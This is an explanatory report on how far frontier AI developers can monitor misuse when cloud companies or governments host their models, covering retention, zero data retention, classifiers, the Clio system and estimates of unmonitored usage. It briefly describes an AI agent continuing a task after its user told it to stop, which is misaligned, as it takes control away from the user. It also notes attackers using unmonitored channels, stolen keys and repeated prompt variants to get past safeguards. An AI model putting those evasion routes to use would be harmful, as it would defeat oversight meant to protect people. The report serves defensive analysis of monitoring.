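# What AI developers can see of misuse when cloud companies and governments run their models

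## Who runs a frontier model and who can read its traffic

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are the best-known families. The company that trains such a model, its developer, usually keeps the model on servers and sells access to it. A customer sends text over the internet, and the servers run the model on that text and send back an answer.

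Some people use frontier models to write scam emails or break into computer networks. Developers try to catch them, mostly by inspecting traffic, which is the requests sent to a model and the answers it returns. But a developer can only inspect traffic that reaches it, and much of it never does. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run other companies' models on their own servers for their cloud customers, and some governments run models on closed networks. The host is the organisation that operates the servers where a request is answered. A channel is a route by which customers reach a model, such as the developer's own app or a cloud company's service. A developer may see all the traffic on one channel and none on another, and users often can't tell whether the developer can see theirs.

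### A request to the developer

Suppose a bank builds a tool that uses Claude to summarise loan contracts. The tool reaches Claude through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. In the simplest case, the bank opens an account with Anthropic and receives an API key, a long secret string that the tool attaches to every request.

When a lawyer at the bank pastes in a contract, Anthropic handles every step. Its servers check the key to identify the account, run the model on the contract and return a summary. They also count the tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure usage, and Anthropic charges the bank for them. AWS's *Build AI agents that scale*, a guide for startups from Amazon's cloud division, confirms that customers on this route use only Anthropic's keys and pay only Anthropic's invoices.

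The contract and the summary are the content of the request. The request also produces metadata, which is information about the request that includes none of its text, such as the account it came from, the time and the number of tokens. Metadata also includes scores from classifiers, which are automated systems that score content for signs of harmful use. OpenAI describes the outputs of its classifiers as metadata derived from customer content. This is accurate, because a high score for "likely hacking" reveals something about a prompt without repeating its text.

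By default, Anthropic keeps the contract for a time after the bank has its summary. Keeping content for a set period after answering a request is called retention. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the standard retention period for API customers as up to 30 days. OpenAI also keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and those logs can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs.

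If a classifier finds something suspicious, it flags the request or the account as possible misuse. A nurse asking about overdoses could be flagged as easily as a poisoner. A flag also changes how long records are kept. Anthropic keeps flagged content for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A flag can also lead to human review, in which a person reads the retained content and judges what the user was doing. The reviewer may work for the developer, the host or the customer.

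### The same request to a cloud company

Suppose the bank runs most of its software on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and prefers to get Claude there too. It uses Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for accessing models from many developers. The lawyer pastes in the same contract, but this time the tool signs the request with the bank's AWS credentials, and AWS checks the signature. AWS runs the model, processes the contract and the summary, and adds the charge to the bank's AWS bill.

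Anthropic's part ended when it delivered the model. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps a separate "Model Deployment Account" for each developer whose models it sells, in each region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts and copies the developer's software into them. The developer has no access to the accounts afterwards, so it can't read Bedrock's logs, customers' prompts or the model's outputs.

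So the lawyer may get the same summary from the same model, and Anthropic will never see the contract, though AWS might. AWS runs its own automated abuse detection on Bedrock, and for a few of the newest Claude models, its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for AWS employees to review flagged traffic. The problem for the developer is that this monitoring happens inside another company.

### The name on the bill

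Since 11 May 2026, some customers who pay Amazon have had their requests answered by Anthropic. AWS launched a service that day called Claude Platform on AWS, which customers log in to with AWS credentials and pay for through AWS, but Anthropic runs the model. AWS tells customers that by using the service they authorise it to transfer their content and metadata to Anthropic.

Detecting misuse depends on who operates the service, not who owns the machines. At launch, Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* told customers that their data would leave Amazon's infrastructure. But for workspaces created from 18 September 2026 onwards, Anthropic uses AWS infrastructure to run the model and store the content, according to its *Claude Platform on AWS*. For these workspaces, Amazon owns the hardware, checks the login and sends the bill, while Anthropic still operates the service and processes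 the prompts.

Microsoft's model service on Azure, Foundry, offers models from two rival developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers pay for both through Azure. When a customer uses an OpenAI model, Microsoft runs it and states that prompts and completions are not available to OpenAI. When the customer uses Claude, Anthropic runs the model and reads what its own classifiers flag. In one of the two hosting options, the flagged content stays on Azure hardware for Anthropic to review, but according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, classifier scores, identifiers and billing data go to Anthropic's own systems.

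Google Cloud now sells Claude in both forms, labeled "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". The table shows who does what on five of the channels for buying Claude.

| Channel | Checks the login | Runs the model | Processes the content | Sends the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API, bought directly | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | AWS |
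| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google | Google | Google |

Users reach frontier models through four kinds of channel. Two are developer-run: the developer operates the model and either sells access directly or sells it through a cloud company, which handles the login and billing while the developer still answers the requests. On a cloud-run channel, the cloud company operates its own copy of the model, and the developer has no direct access to the content of the traffic. The fourth kind runs on a government network, on systems that a state agency or its contractor controls, and the agency decides what, if anything, the developer hears about how the model is used.

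Cloud-run and government use overlap because agencies also buy from cloud companies. Anthropic sends customers to Bedrock if they need FedRAMP High, a demanding US federal security authorisation for cloud services, or IL4 and IL5, the Pentagon's ratings for systems that hold sensitive unclassified data.

### Why customers want the developer kept out

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data for the controller, on its instructions, is a data processor. In the running example, the bank is the controller of the borrower's details in the loan contract, and whoever runs Claude over that contract is the processor. The processor is AWS on Bedrock and Anthropic in Foundry, even though the Foundry customer bought the service from Microsoft.

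This matters to the bank because it is responsible for its processors. It needs a contract with each of them, and its compliance staff must check that each can be trusted with customers' records. The bank did this with Amazon or Microsoft years ago, and adding Anthropic means doing it again with a younger company. InfoQ (2026) reported this complaint from European software architects when Claude became generally available in Foundry. One of them, Gregor Beuster, expected Anthropic's role as operator to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise". He wrote that OpenAI's models on Azure were much easier to get approved.

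InfoQ also pointed out that Anthropic, an American company, falls under the US CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad. That concern is real, but it can't explain the preference for Microsoft, which is also American. Familiarity and existing contracts probably explain more of that preference.

Hospitals and law firms have further reasons to avoid having copies of their data stored. A law firm owes its clients confidentiality, and in many places a careless disclosure to an outsider can weaken the legal privilege that keeps their communications from the other side in a lawsuit. A hospital in the United States must comply with HIPAA, the federal law on health information, which requires a signed Business Associate Agreement with any vendor that handles patient records. A hacker can steal a stored copy, and a court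 can order someone to produce it, so the surest protection for all of these customers is to have no copy at all.

Some customers therefore want zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider doesn't store content once it has answered the request. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines ZDR in almost the same words, with exceptions for legal obligations and for combating misuse. The misuse exception is broad as written, because Anthropic may keep the content of any session it flags for up to two years. OpenAI also has exceptions, such as keeping any uploaded image that its scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can check it. Both companies grant ZDR only to customers they approve, and OpenAI makes those customers responsible for making sure their own users follow its policies.

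ZDR also covers less than its name suggests. At Anthropic, it excludes the consumer versions of Claude and features that can't work without storage, such as batch jobs, which Anthropic keeps for 29 days. It applies only to content, so Anthropic still retains its safety classifiers' results for ZDR customers.

ZDR differs from a cloud-run channel in that Anthropic still receives the requests, though the two are easy to confuse because a privacy-minded bank might ask for either. Under ZDR on Anthropic's own API, the loan contract passes through Anthropic's servers, where classifiers can score it and Anthropic can block or flag the request. Anthropic doesn't keep the request afterward unless something looks wrong. On Bedrock, Anthropic never receives the request.

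Discarding conversations makes some attacks harder to detect. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quoted Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, on attacks that only become visible across several conversations. A user might ask about a weakness in a company's software one day and about remote access, or which security tools would detect an intruder, on another. Each question has innocent explanations, but together they look like preparation for a break-in. A system that has discarded the first conversation can't connect them.

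Anthropic concluded that it had to store content from its most capable models for 30 days. It expected customers who were used to ZDR to dislike the rule, and it admitted that this could hurt the business. Companies don't usually say that about rules their customers barely notice, so this is fairly good evidence of how much customers care about retention. OpenAI was testing a way to look for patterns over time without holding readable content.

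Customers demand zero data retention (ZDR), but it is less clear how far the law requires it. Anthropic used to require ZDR for API customers who needed HIPAA compliance. It now offers them an alternative that lets it keep data under safeguards such as encryption and access controls. So for hospitals, at least, ZDR was partly Anthropic's own requirement. But Anthropic doesn't offer this alternative on Claude Platform on AWS or in Foundry, and it directs AWS customers who need HIPAA readiness to Bedrock. A hospital that follows this advice and buys Claude through its AWS account therefore uses a channel Anthropic can't read.

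### What a developer can claim from part of the traffic

Developers make public claims based on what they can see, including in threat reports, which describe misuse that a company has found and stopped. A typical case describes who was behind a set of accounts, what they asked the model to do and how the company blocked them. Cloud companies publish such reports too. Journalists and officials treat the reports as evidence of how criminals and spies use AI, and little other evidence is available.

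Other claims support a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards those capabilities require. A framework might call for extra protections once a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. Tests before release can show what a model can do, but checking whether people try to misuse those capabilities, and whether the safeguards stop them, requires information about traffic after release.

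A monitoring system's coverage is the share of a model's total usage that the system examines. Low coverage makes both kinds of claim harder to interpret. In an invented example, a developer monitors channels that carry 60% of its model's usage and finds 300 accounts engaged in serious misuse over a year. If misuse were spread evenly and the monitoring were equally good everywhere, full coverage would have found 500 accounts.

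There is no particular reason to expect misuse to be spread evenly. The estimate of 500 is too high if cloud customers are more respectable on average, which they may be, since many are large companies with contracts and compliance departments. It is too low if careful attackers choose the channel the developer isn't monitoring, or steal the credentials of a respectable company that uses it. The 300 known cases can't show which is true, because they all come from monitored usage. The problem is worse when a developer reports finding nothing. In the example, "We have found no attempts to do this" covers only 60% of usage, and a reader who doesn't know the figure will likely take it to cover everything.

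Developers can see the least when a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, because anyone can run a copy on their own machines and the developer has no channel to monitor. When a developer keeps the weights private, what it can see depends on how much usage runs through each channel, what each host stores, and what each host passes back. Outsiders rarely get to see all of these facts together. This raises the question of what a developer can honestly claim about the misuse of its model when it sees only part of the usage.

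## How misuse is found in stored requests

A developer can use automated systems to check requests for misuse as they arrive, and investigators can later search stored requests for activity that seemed harmless at the time. Searching stored requests takes far more data than checking them on arrival, so it is affected more when a developer deletes content quickly or never receives it.

### From the first request to a ban

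Suppose a thief steals the API key from the bank's contract tool and uses it to prepare break-ins at other companies. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes real misuse through stolen customer credentials.

The thief starts by asking about a weakness in some remote-access software. A classifier scores the request while the model is handling it. The classifier needs the content only for that moment, so it works under ZDR too. The bank's own security team might ask the same thing, and nothing in the text shows who is asking, so the classifier gives the request a medium score and the model answers. A request for finished malware might have scored high enough for the system to block it.

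A classifier can flag a request even when it gives it a middling score. The flag is metadata that records the type of harm, the score, the time and the account. Investigators need the account identifier to tell whether suspicious requests came from one person or many, and they need the content of the requests to check whether the classifier was right.

Next, someone has to store unflagged exchanges as well as flagged ones, because the thief's most revealing request may be one that the classifier passed. Storage also allows slower and more expensive checks. In May 2025 Anthropic described using "more powerful offline classifiers", which run outside the live exchange, to find jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its rules).

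Investigators and their software then search for links between requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. On the bank's account, they might notice requests sent at three in the morning, using ten times the usual number of tokens, on subjects unrelated to loans. The times and token counts are metadata, but the change of subject shows only in the content. Spotting either kind of change depends on a record of what the bank normally does.

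If the thief has keys from two more companies, investigators need something that connects the three accounts. This could be content, such as the same target appearing in all three, or identity data, such as a shared network address. A developer has neither for requests that go through a cloud-run channel.

A person then reads the linked exchanges and decides whether they come from a thief, an authorised security test or a new employee working odd hours. The customer's identity matters a lot, since a question about breaking into a server is more suspicious from a tool that summarises loan contracts than from a security-testing firm. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* limits this reading to a small set of approved reviewers, who can open conversations only through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each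 access. Under the customer-held storage that Anthropic began offering in November 2026, the customer's security team reads the flagged exchanges and reports back, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. Anthropic gets only metadata, so it has to rely on the customer's account of what the exchanges contained.

The usual actions against an account are a warning, a suspension or a ban. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, nearly 8,000 a day, so it is very unlikely that a person read the conversations behind each one. A ban would be the wrong response to the stolen key, because the bank is a victim. The bank needs to be told to cancel the key, and only a company that knows who the customer is can tell it. Identity matters for ordinary bans too, since a banned user can open another account if nobody can connect it to the old one.

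Finally, the developer can use the case to improve its classifiers, so that the next thief's first question scores higher. This also requires the content of requests, including those that no classifier flagged. With only metadata, a developer could count how many requests a classifier flagged but couldn't find the misuse it missed.

### Why one request can look harmless

Some misuse shows only across requests. Anthropic's simplest example is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. Suppose the safeguards have a 99.5% chance of stopping each variation. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. The repetition is easy to see in a log, and 300 near-copies of a refused prompt from one account are much harder to explain innocently than a single one, which could come from a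 curious teenager.

Anthropic also mentions espionage and data extortion. These are long projects made of small tasks, many of which system administrators also do for legitimate reasons. The combination of tasks reveals the misuse, for example when twenty of them all concern a company the user doesn't work for.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives similar examples and adds one that doesn't require a malicious user. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a long task by taking many actions on its own, might keep going after its user has told it to stop. Each action could be normal by itself and wrong only because of the earlier instruction.

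None of this establishes how long the records need to be kept. Anthropic argues for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" but, as Help Net Security noted, not for 30 days in particular. The Stack quoted Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, as saying that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour", which sounds like much less than a month. But the right length depends on how quickly an attacker works and how much evidence investigators want before they act.

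### A hypothetical account with one weak flag every three days

Suppose an account draws one weak flag every three days, starting on day 1. Investigators act once they have read five flagged exchanges and concluded that all five belong to one project. Suppose also that the flags are too weak to trigger the two-year storage that Anthropic allows for flagged content, so the normal deletion date applies.

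With 30-day retention, the fifth flag arrives on day 13 and the host still has all five exchanges. Investigators can act that day.

With 7-day retention, the host deletes the first exchange on day 8, and the fourth flag doesn't arrive until day 10, so investigators never have more than three exchanges to read at once. The account could continue for a year and draw more than 120 flags without meeting the standard for action. Under ZDR, each exchange is gone long before the next flagged one arrives.

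Suppose the same person alternates between two hosts that don't pool their records, so each host sees one flag every six days. With 30-day retention, the first host gets its fifth flag on day 25, twelve days later than a single host would have. By then the person has drawn nine flags in total. The second host gets its fifth on day 28.

| Retention | Hosts | Most flagged exchanges a host can hold at once | Investigators first have five |
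|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | One | 10 | Day 13 |
| 7 days | One | 3 | Never |
| ZDR | One | 1, during the request | Never |
| 30 days | Two | 5 | Day 25 |
| 7 days | Two | 2 | Never |
| ZDR | Two | 1, during the request | Never |

The results are sensitive to the invented numbers. If investigators acted on three linked flags, a single host that keeps requests for 7 days would catch the account on day 7.

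The table also leaves out what metadata can do. Anthropic keeps classifier scores for years, even for ZDR customers, so it could still count the weak flags on one account. But a count can't show that the flags belong to one project. A hospital's toxicology department might trigger a weak flag every three days indefinitely. If investigators acted on the count alone, they would ban some toxicologists. Otherwise, they would have to wait for the attacker to do something more obvious.

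### Learning from conversations without reading them

A company can search stored content without having a person read all of it. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to find patterns across large numbers of conversations. A small Claude model first summarises each conversation in a sentence or two, leaving out names and other private details. Software converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and then sorts the summaries into clusters. A larger Claude model reads a sample from each cluster and gives it a title and a description. The system drops clusters that come from too few accounts, and a last automated check removes any description that still contains private information. An analyst sees the descriptions but not the conversations. The estimated cost was about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

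To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second artificial set, about harmful subjects, it categorized 84% correctly. They also tested privacy on 5,000 real conversations, and an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from this kind of output, disputes how well Clio protects users.

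When Anthropic uses Clio to catch misuse, it turns off some of Clio's privacy protections. It skips the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts and read the suspicious conversations. In this use, Clio mainly reduces how much staff have to read by showing them where to look.

It did find misuse that no check on single conversations could have found. One large cluster contained requests from many different accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff looked into the accounts, concluded that someone was running them together to produce spam, and removed the accounts. Another cluster contained sexual role-play from many accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt structure, and further investigation found accounts reselling access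 to Claude.

Clio is much worse at finding rare misuse. Tamkin and colleagues say that it isn't useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse", because one conversation doesn't form a pattern. For example, someone trying to build a biological weapon may be the only person on the service doing so. The researchers also say that Clio can't prove that a kind of behaviour is absent, so finding none is weak evidence that nobody is attempting it.

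The results published in *Clio* cover only the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They leave out all business and API customers. Anthropic also ran the Clio tool on part of its own API traffic for safety investigations, but didn't publish those results. It excluded some accounts from that analysis, such as those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

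Later work covered more business use. In September 2025 Anthropic published its first analysis of a large fraction of the traffic on its own API, as part of the Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. The January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026), used anonymised Claude.ai and API transcripts from November 2025, and in June Anthropic linked survey answers to usage data. These reports show that the method works on business traffic, but they study work and the economy, so they don't show how much of that traffic is misuse. The API data also leaves out Bedrock, because it comes only from Anthropic's own API.

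### Whether real-time classifiers are enough

A bank that wants ZDR could reasonably ask why a developer needs stored requests when real-time classifiers can stop an answer before anyone uses it. In the example above, investigators acted on day 13, after the account had received twelve days of help. A classifier also leaves no archive of loan contracts for a hacker to steal. If it lets too much misuse through, the developer could make it stricter.

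But a stricter classifier still checks one exchange at a time, and it will flag more innocent people. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers were already flagging requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A classifier strict enough to catch the thief's first question about remote-access software would also stop many security staff from doing their jobs.

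Investigators can also find misuse that nobody trained a classifier to recognise. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop. It didn't expect to predict every way people might abuse this, so it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was using a computer, then used the results to adjust its safeguards and act against accounts. Before that year's US elections, it also picked out conversations about politics, and staff reviewed the clusters Clio made from them. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaign material, which its rules prohibit.

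In *Clio*, Tamkin and colleagues also took 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from late 2024 and had a Claude model rate how concerning each one was. They then compared the average rating in each cluster with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged conversations in it. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The classifiers mostly flagged conversations in the right clusters, but they had large gaps. They flagged only 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also often missed sexually explicit text when users asked for a translation of it.

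These gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. They concern fiction and sexual content, and classifiers for hacking or biological weapons may do better or worse. The classifiers were compared with another model's judgments, although these agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample of 200 conversations. Claude may also have refused some of the unflagged requests, and Anthropic ran other classifiers that the comparison left out. The evidence for retrospective search has a similar weakness, since the coordinated networks in *Clio* were producing spam and explicit role-play, which are very different from espionage. *Clio* doesn't give a count of serious attacks that classifiers missed and investigators later caught, which would be far more useful.

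OpenAI's position is better evidence on this point because the company had a commercial reason to say that checking each request was enough. In August 2026 it was offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most advanced models, while Anthropic required retention. OpenAI still acknowledged that its existing ZDR safeguards judge interactions individually and that some serious risks may appear only across several interactions.

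Real-time classifiers are still the more important protection where a single answer could do the damage, because a user who received a dangerous recipe will still have it when it is found in the logs two weeks later. Retrospective search matters more for attacks that need many requests, and it is hard to see what could replace it in cases of stolen credentials.

Anthropic's *Covered Models* nevertheless offers eligible organisations temporary ZDR on the Fable models, the most capable ones Anthropic sells generally, until they can move to customer-held storage. The offer covers their internal business applications, real-time classifiers keep running, and Anthropic can withdraw it. Anthropic apparently considers that risk acceptable for customers it has approved. But approving the bank doesn't stop someone who has stolen the bank's key, and a classifier that judges one request at a time can't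 tell the thief's requests from the bank's.

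## How much usage runs through cloud companies

A developer can't search requests it never receives, so the share it can check for misuse depends on how many go to other companies' servers. Anthropic is the easiest developer to study here because it had to publish its accounts before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October.

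Sales through Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* puts total revenue for those six months at $16.3 billion, so customers spent about $7.8 billion on Claude through the three cloud companies.

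Reuters had already seen a confidential draft of the prospectus. Its report, published in Business Standard as *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), gives the share for the years between as 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, when these sales came to about $2.16 billion. The share has barely changed since 2025, but cloud customers spent more than three and a half times as much in six months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

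The 47% and the 48% cover different companies. The 2025 figure includes only Amazon and Google, because Anthropic didn't sign its cloud deal with Microsoft until that November. The 2026 figure also includes Microsoft. If Microsoft's customers spent much on Claude in early 2026, the combined share of Amazon and Google must have fallen. Anthropic could then see more of how Claude is used, because it runs Claude itself for Microsoft's customers.

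The 48% figure also covers only the period to the end of June. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. If the cloud companies' share held, another $8.1 billion would have come through them, but that share may have changed. Among customers who spend at least $100,000 a year, the proportion who used one of Anthropic's own applications as well as its platform for software builders rose from around 30% in late 2025 to more than 50% in the third quarter. More use of Anthropic's own applications would lower the cloud share. On the other hand, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) lists data retention on the Fable models among the reasons for a weak third quarter, and customers who dislike Anthropic storing their data have a reason to buy elsewhere.

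### Why a share of revenue isn't a share of usage

Usage through cloud companies is hard to estimate partly because AI developers record revenue from those sales differently. *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (Axios, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense. For some partner sales, OpenAI records only the part it keeps. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the choice depends on which company is the "principal" in the sale, roughly the one that controls the customer relationship and has to deliver the product.

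Anthropic regards itself as the principal because it sets the prices, delivers the service and contracts directly with these customers. Responsibility for a product is a legal and commercial matter, so Anthropic can be the principal in a Bedrock sale without handling the customer's requests or seeing any prompts.

The percentage depends on how Anthropic records these sales. In 2025 the cloud companies kept about $351 million, or 16 cents of every dollar they sold. If Anthropic had recorded only what was left, sales through them would have made up about 43% of its revenue instead of 47%. The difference looks larger for the first half of 2026. Fees to channel partners, a group that includes the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If all of that went to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, they kept about 35 cents on the dollar, and recording only what was left would lower the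 share of revenue from sales through them from 48% to about 38%. It would be surprising if the rate had doubled in one year, so other partners may have received some of the money.

OpenAI has told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. But the full amount customers pay is the better number for estimating usage, because a customer's bill rises with the number of tokens it uses, whichever company keeps the money.

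Even the full bill shows only roughly how many tokens customers used, because developers charge more per token for their larger models and big customers often negotiate discounts. A dollar spent through Bedrock could buy more or less usage than a dollar paid to Anthropic directly. Without evidence either way, it seems reasonable to treat them as equal.

Subscriptions are a bigger source of error, and the direction of that error is clearer. They probably make the revenue figures understate the share of its total usage that Anthropic can see. In 2025 about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's revenue came from metered use, where customers pay for what they use, and $789 million came from subscriptions. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten questions as for several hundred, and a programmer who leaves Claude working all day can use far more than the fee would buy at metered prices. Free users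 pay nothing. Most of this subscription and free usage is on Anthropic's own apps, where Anthropic can see it.

If nearly all the cloud companies' sales of Claude in 2025 were metered, those sales were about 57% of Anthropic's metered revenue. Anthropic may therefore have received most of the conversations people had with Claude that year but less than half of the paid work that companies' software sent to Claude.

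A few customers also have a large effect on these figures. Two unnamed companies each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If one of them had moved all its requests from Anthropic's API to Bedrock, the share of revenue from requests that Anthropic can't read would have risen by 12 percentage points. The share could also stay steady from year to year while several customers moved in each direction, if their moves offset each other.

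### What Anthropic can read within the 48%, and what it can't outside it

The 48% may include sales of services where Anthropic runs the model, so it doesn't measure how much usage is hidden from Anthropic. The press accounts describe these sales as ones where the cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. That description fits Claude in Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic runs the model. It also fits Claude Platform on AWS, though that service opened on 11 May and was available for only seven weeks of the half-year. It would also fit any sales of Google's "Anthropic managed" version.

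The 48% also leaves out some hidden usage. Anthropic offers zero data retention in Claude Console, where software builders manage their use of its API, and in Claude Code, its programming tool, for enterprise customers. Investigators can't search most of that usage afterwards. Anthropic also can't open content in customer-held storage, though it gets an alert when the scanning software finds a possible problem, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

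The cloud companies may also use Claude themselves. Anthropic calls them customers as well as distributors in the prospectus, and if they build Claude into their own products, what they pay for it may not be included in the 48%.

A developer can read a request without knowing who sent it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that customer verification varies by access channel and that this could limit its ability to keep malicious users out. This applies both to services Anthropic runs and to those it doesn't. On Claude Platform on AWS, for example, Anthropic can read a suspicious request, but AWS checked the login. The prospectus's separate warning about "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" concerns how much the cloud companies know about Anthropic's business.

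### A rough estimate of the hidden share

The published figures only limit what the hidden share could plausibly be. Of every $100 of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, customers paid $48 through cloud companies. If subscriptions brought in the same proportion as in 2025, subscribers paid $17, and metered customers who bought directly from Anthropic paid the remaining $35. To compare usage, we count what a dollar buys at metered prices as one unit and assume that all $48 of cloud sales were metered.

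In a middle case, suppose $6 of the cloud sales were for services that Anthropic runs. Amazon's and Google's servers then handle 42 units, and Anthropic handles 41 metered units, from the $6 plus the $35. Suppose also that subscribers get two units for each dollar, or 34 units in total, and free users add 10. The 42 units that never reach Anthropic are then 33% of the total of 127. If a fifth of the 41 metered units are under ZDR, Anthropic receives but doesn't keep the content of about 8 more units, so it can't later search 40% of the total.

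| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud sales for services Anthropic runs, out of $48 | $12 | $6 | $3 |
| Units of usage per subscription dollar | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Units of free usage | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Metered usage on Anthropic-run services under ZDR | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| **Usage whose content never reaches Anthropic** | 23% | 33% | 43% |
| **Usage whose content Anthropic can't search later** | 26% | 40% | 57% |

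The first four rows are guesses. They give a fair idea of the size of the gap, but the true figure could fall outside the range. On these numbers, about a third of Claude's usage never reaches Anthropic, and only fairly extreme assumptions would put that share below a fifth or above a half. The share that Anthropic can't search later is much less certain, because little is known about how many customers have ZDR. Neither figure accounts for customer-held storage, which began after the period the revenue figures cover.

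The first result depends most on how many units subscribers get per dollar. With everything else in the middle case unchanged, it falls to 29% if they get three and rises to 38% if they get one. It is 28% if $12 of the $48 goes to services that Anthropic runs, and 35% if $3 does.

Token counts for each channel would remove most of this uncertainty. The hosts charge by the token, so they must have counts for their own services. Anthropic counts tokens on the services it runs and knows how many are under ZDR. Even without token counts, a breakdown of the 48% by service (Bedrock, Foundry and the others) would help a lot. Anthropic presumably has one, since it records the full value of each sale.

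Separate figures for each model would be even more useful. An average across all Claude models combines usage of a small model that sorts emails with usage of Fable, which could be much more helpful to someone breaking into a network. Anthropic also has special retention rules for its most capable models, so how much it can see of the usage that worries it most could be quite different from how much it can see overall.

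### OpenAI and Google

The same calculation doesn't work for OpenAI, whose models customers can also get from Microsoft and, since 2026, through Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI records only its own portion of some partner sales, so a percentage from its accounts could make cloud usage look much smaller than it is. Suppose a developer's customers spend $52 directly and $48 through cloud companies, and the developer receives and records 20 cents of each cloud dollar (an invented figure). Its accounts would show $9.60 of cloud revenue out of $61.60, or 16%, although 48% of customer spending went through cloud companies. A low percentage for OpenAI therefore wouldn't prove that it sees more of its models' usage than Anthropic does.

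There are other reasons to think OpenAI sees a larger share of its total usage than Anthropic does. Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* reported in 2025 that Claude's consumer chatbot had far less traffic than ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had told Bloomberg in late 2024 that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, and free users add usage that doesn't appear in subscription revenue. But this evidence is old for this industry, and we can learn little from it about companies that use OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI has no more access to a bank's requests on Azure than Anthropic has to requests on Bedrock.

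OpenAI may also see less of what happens on its own servers in the future. Metz reports that the company is testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its technology is processing them. If many customers adopted it, outsiders would be much less able to judge whether the developer could read a request from the channel it came through.

Google trains Gemini and also owns the cloud service that sells it, so requests go to the developer even when a company uses Gemini through Google Cloud. Knowing what percentage of Gemini's sales come through Google Cloud therefore wouldn't show how much usage is hidden from Google. The amount hidden depends on what Google has promised to delete and which of its employees may read the rest. Google also answers requests to the Google-managed version of Claude, so it is in a better position than Anthropic to notice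 misuse by those customers.

### What the published usage studies leave out

Anthropic's Economic Index studies how people use Claude, but its data leaves out Bedrock, so it can't show what happens on that channel. In the prospectus, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic describes the index more broadly than its data supports, as "aggregated information about Claude's usage across the economy".

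In the $100 example, customers spent $83 at metered prices, and $35 of that went directly to Anthropic. A study of Anthropic's own API would therefore cover only about two-fifths of metered spending, or somewhat more if it included services such as Claude Platform on AWS.

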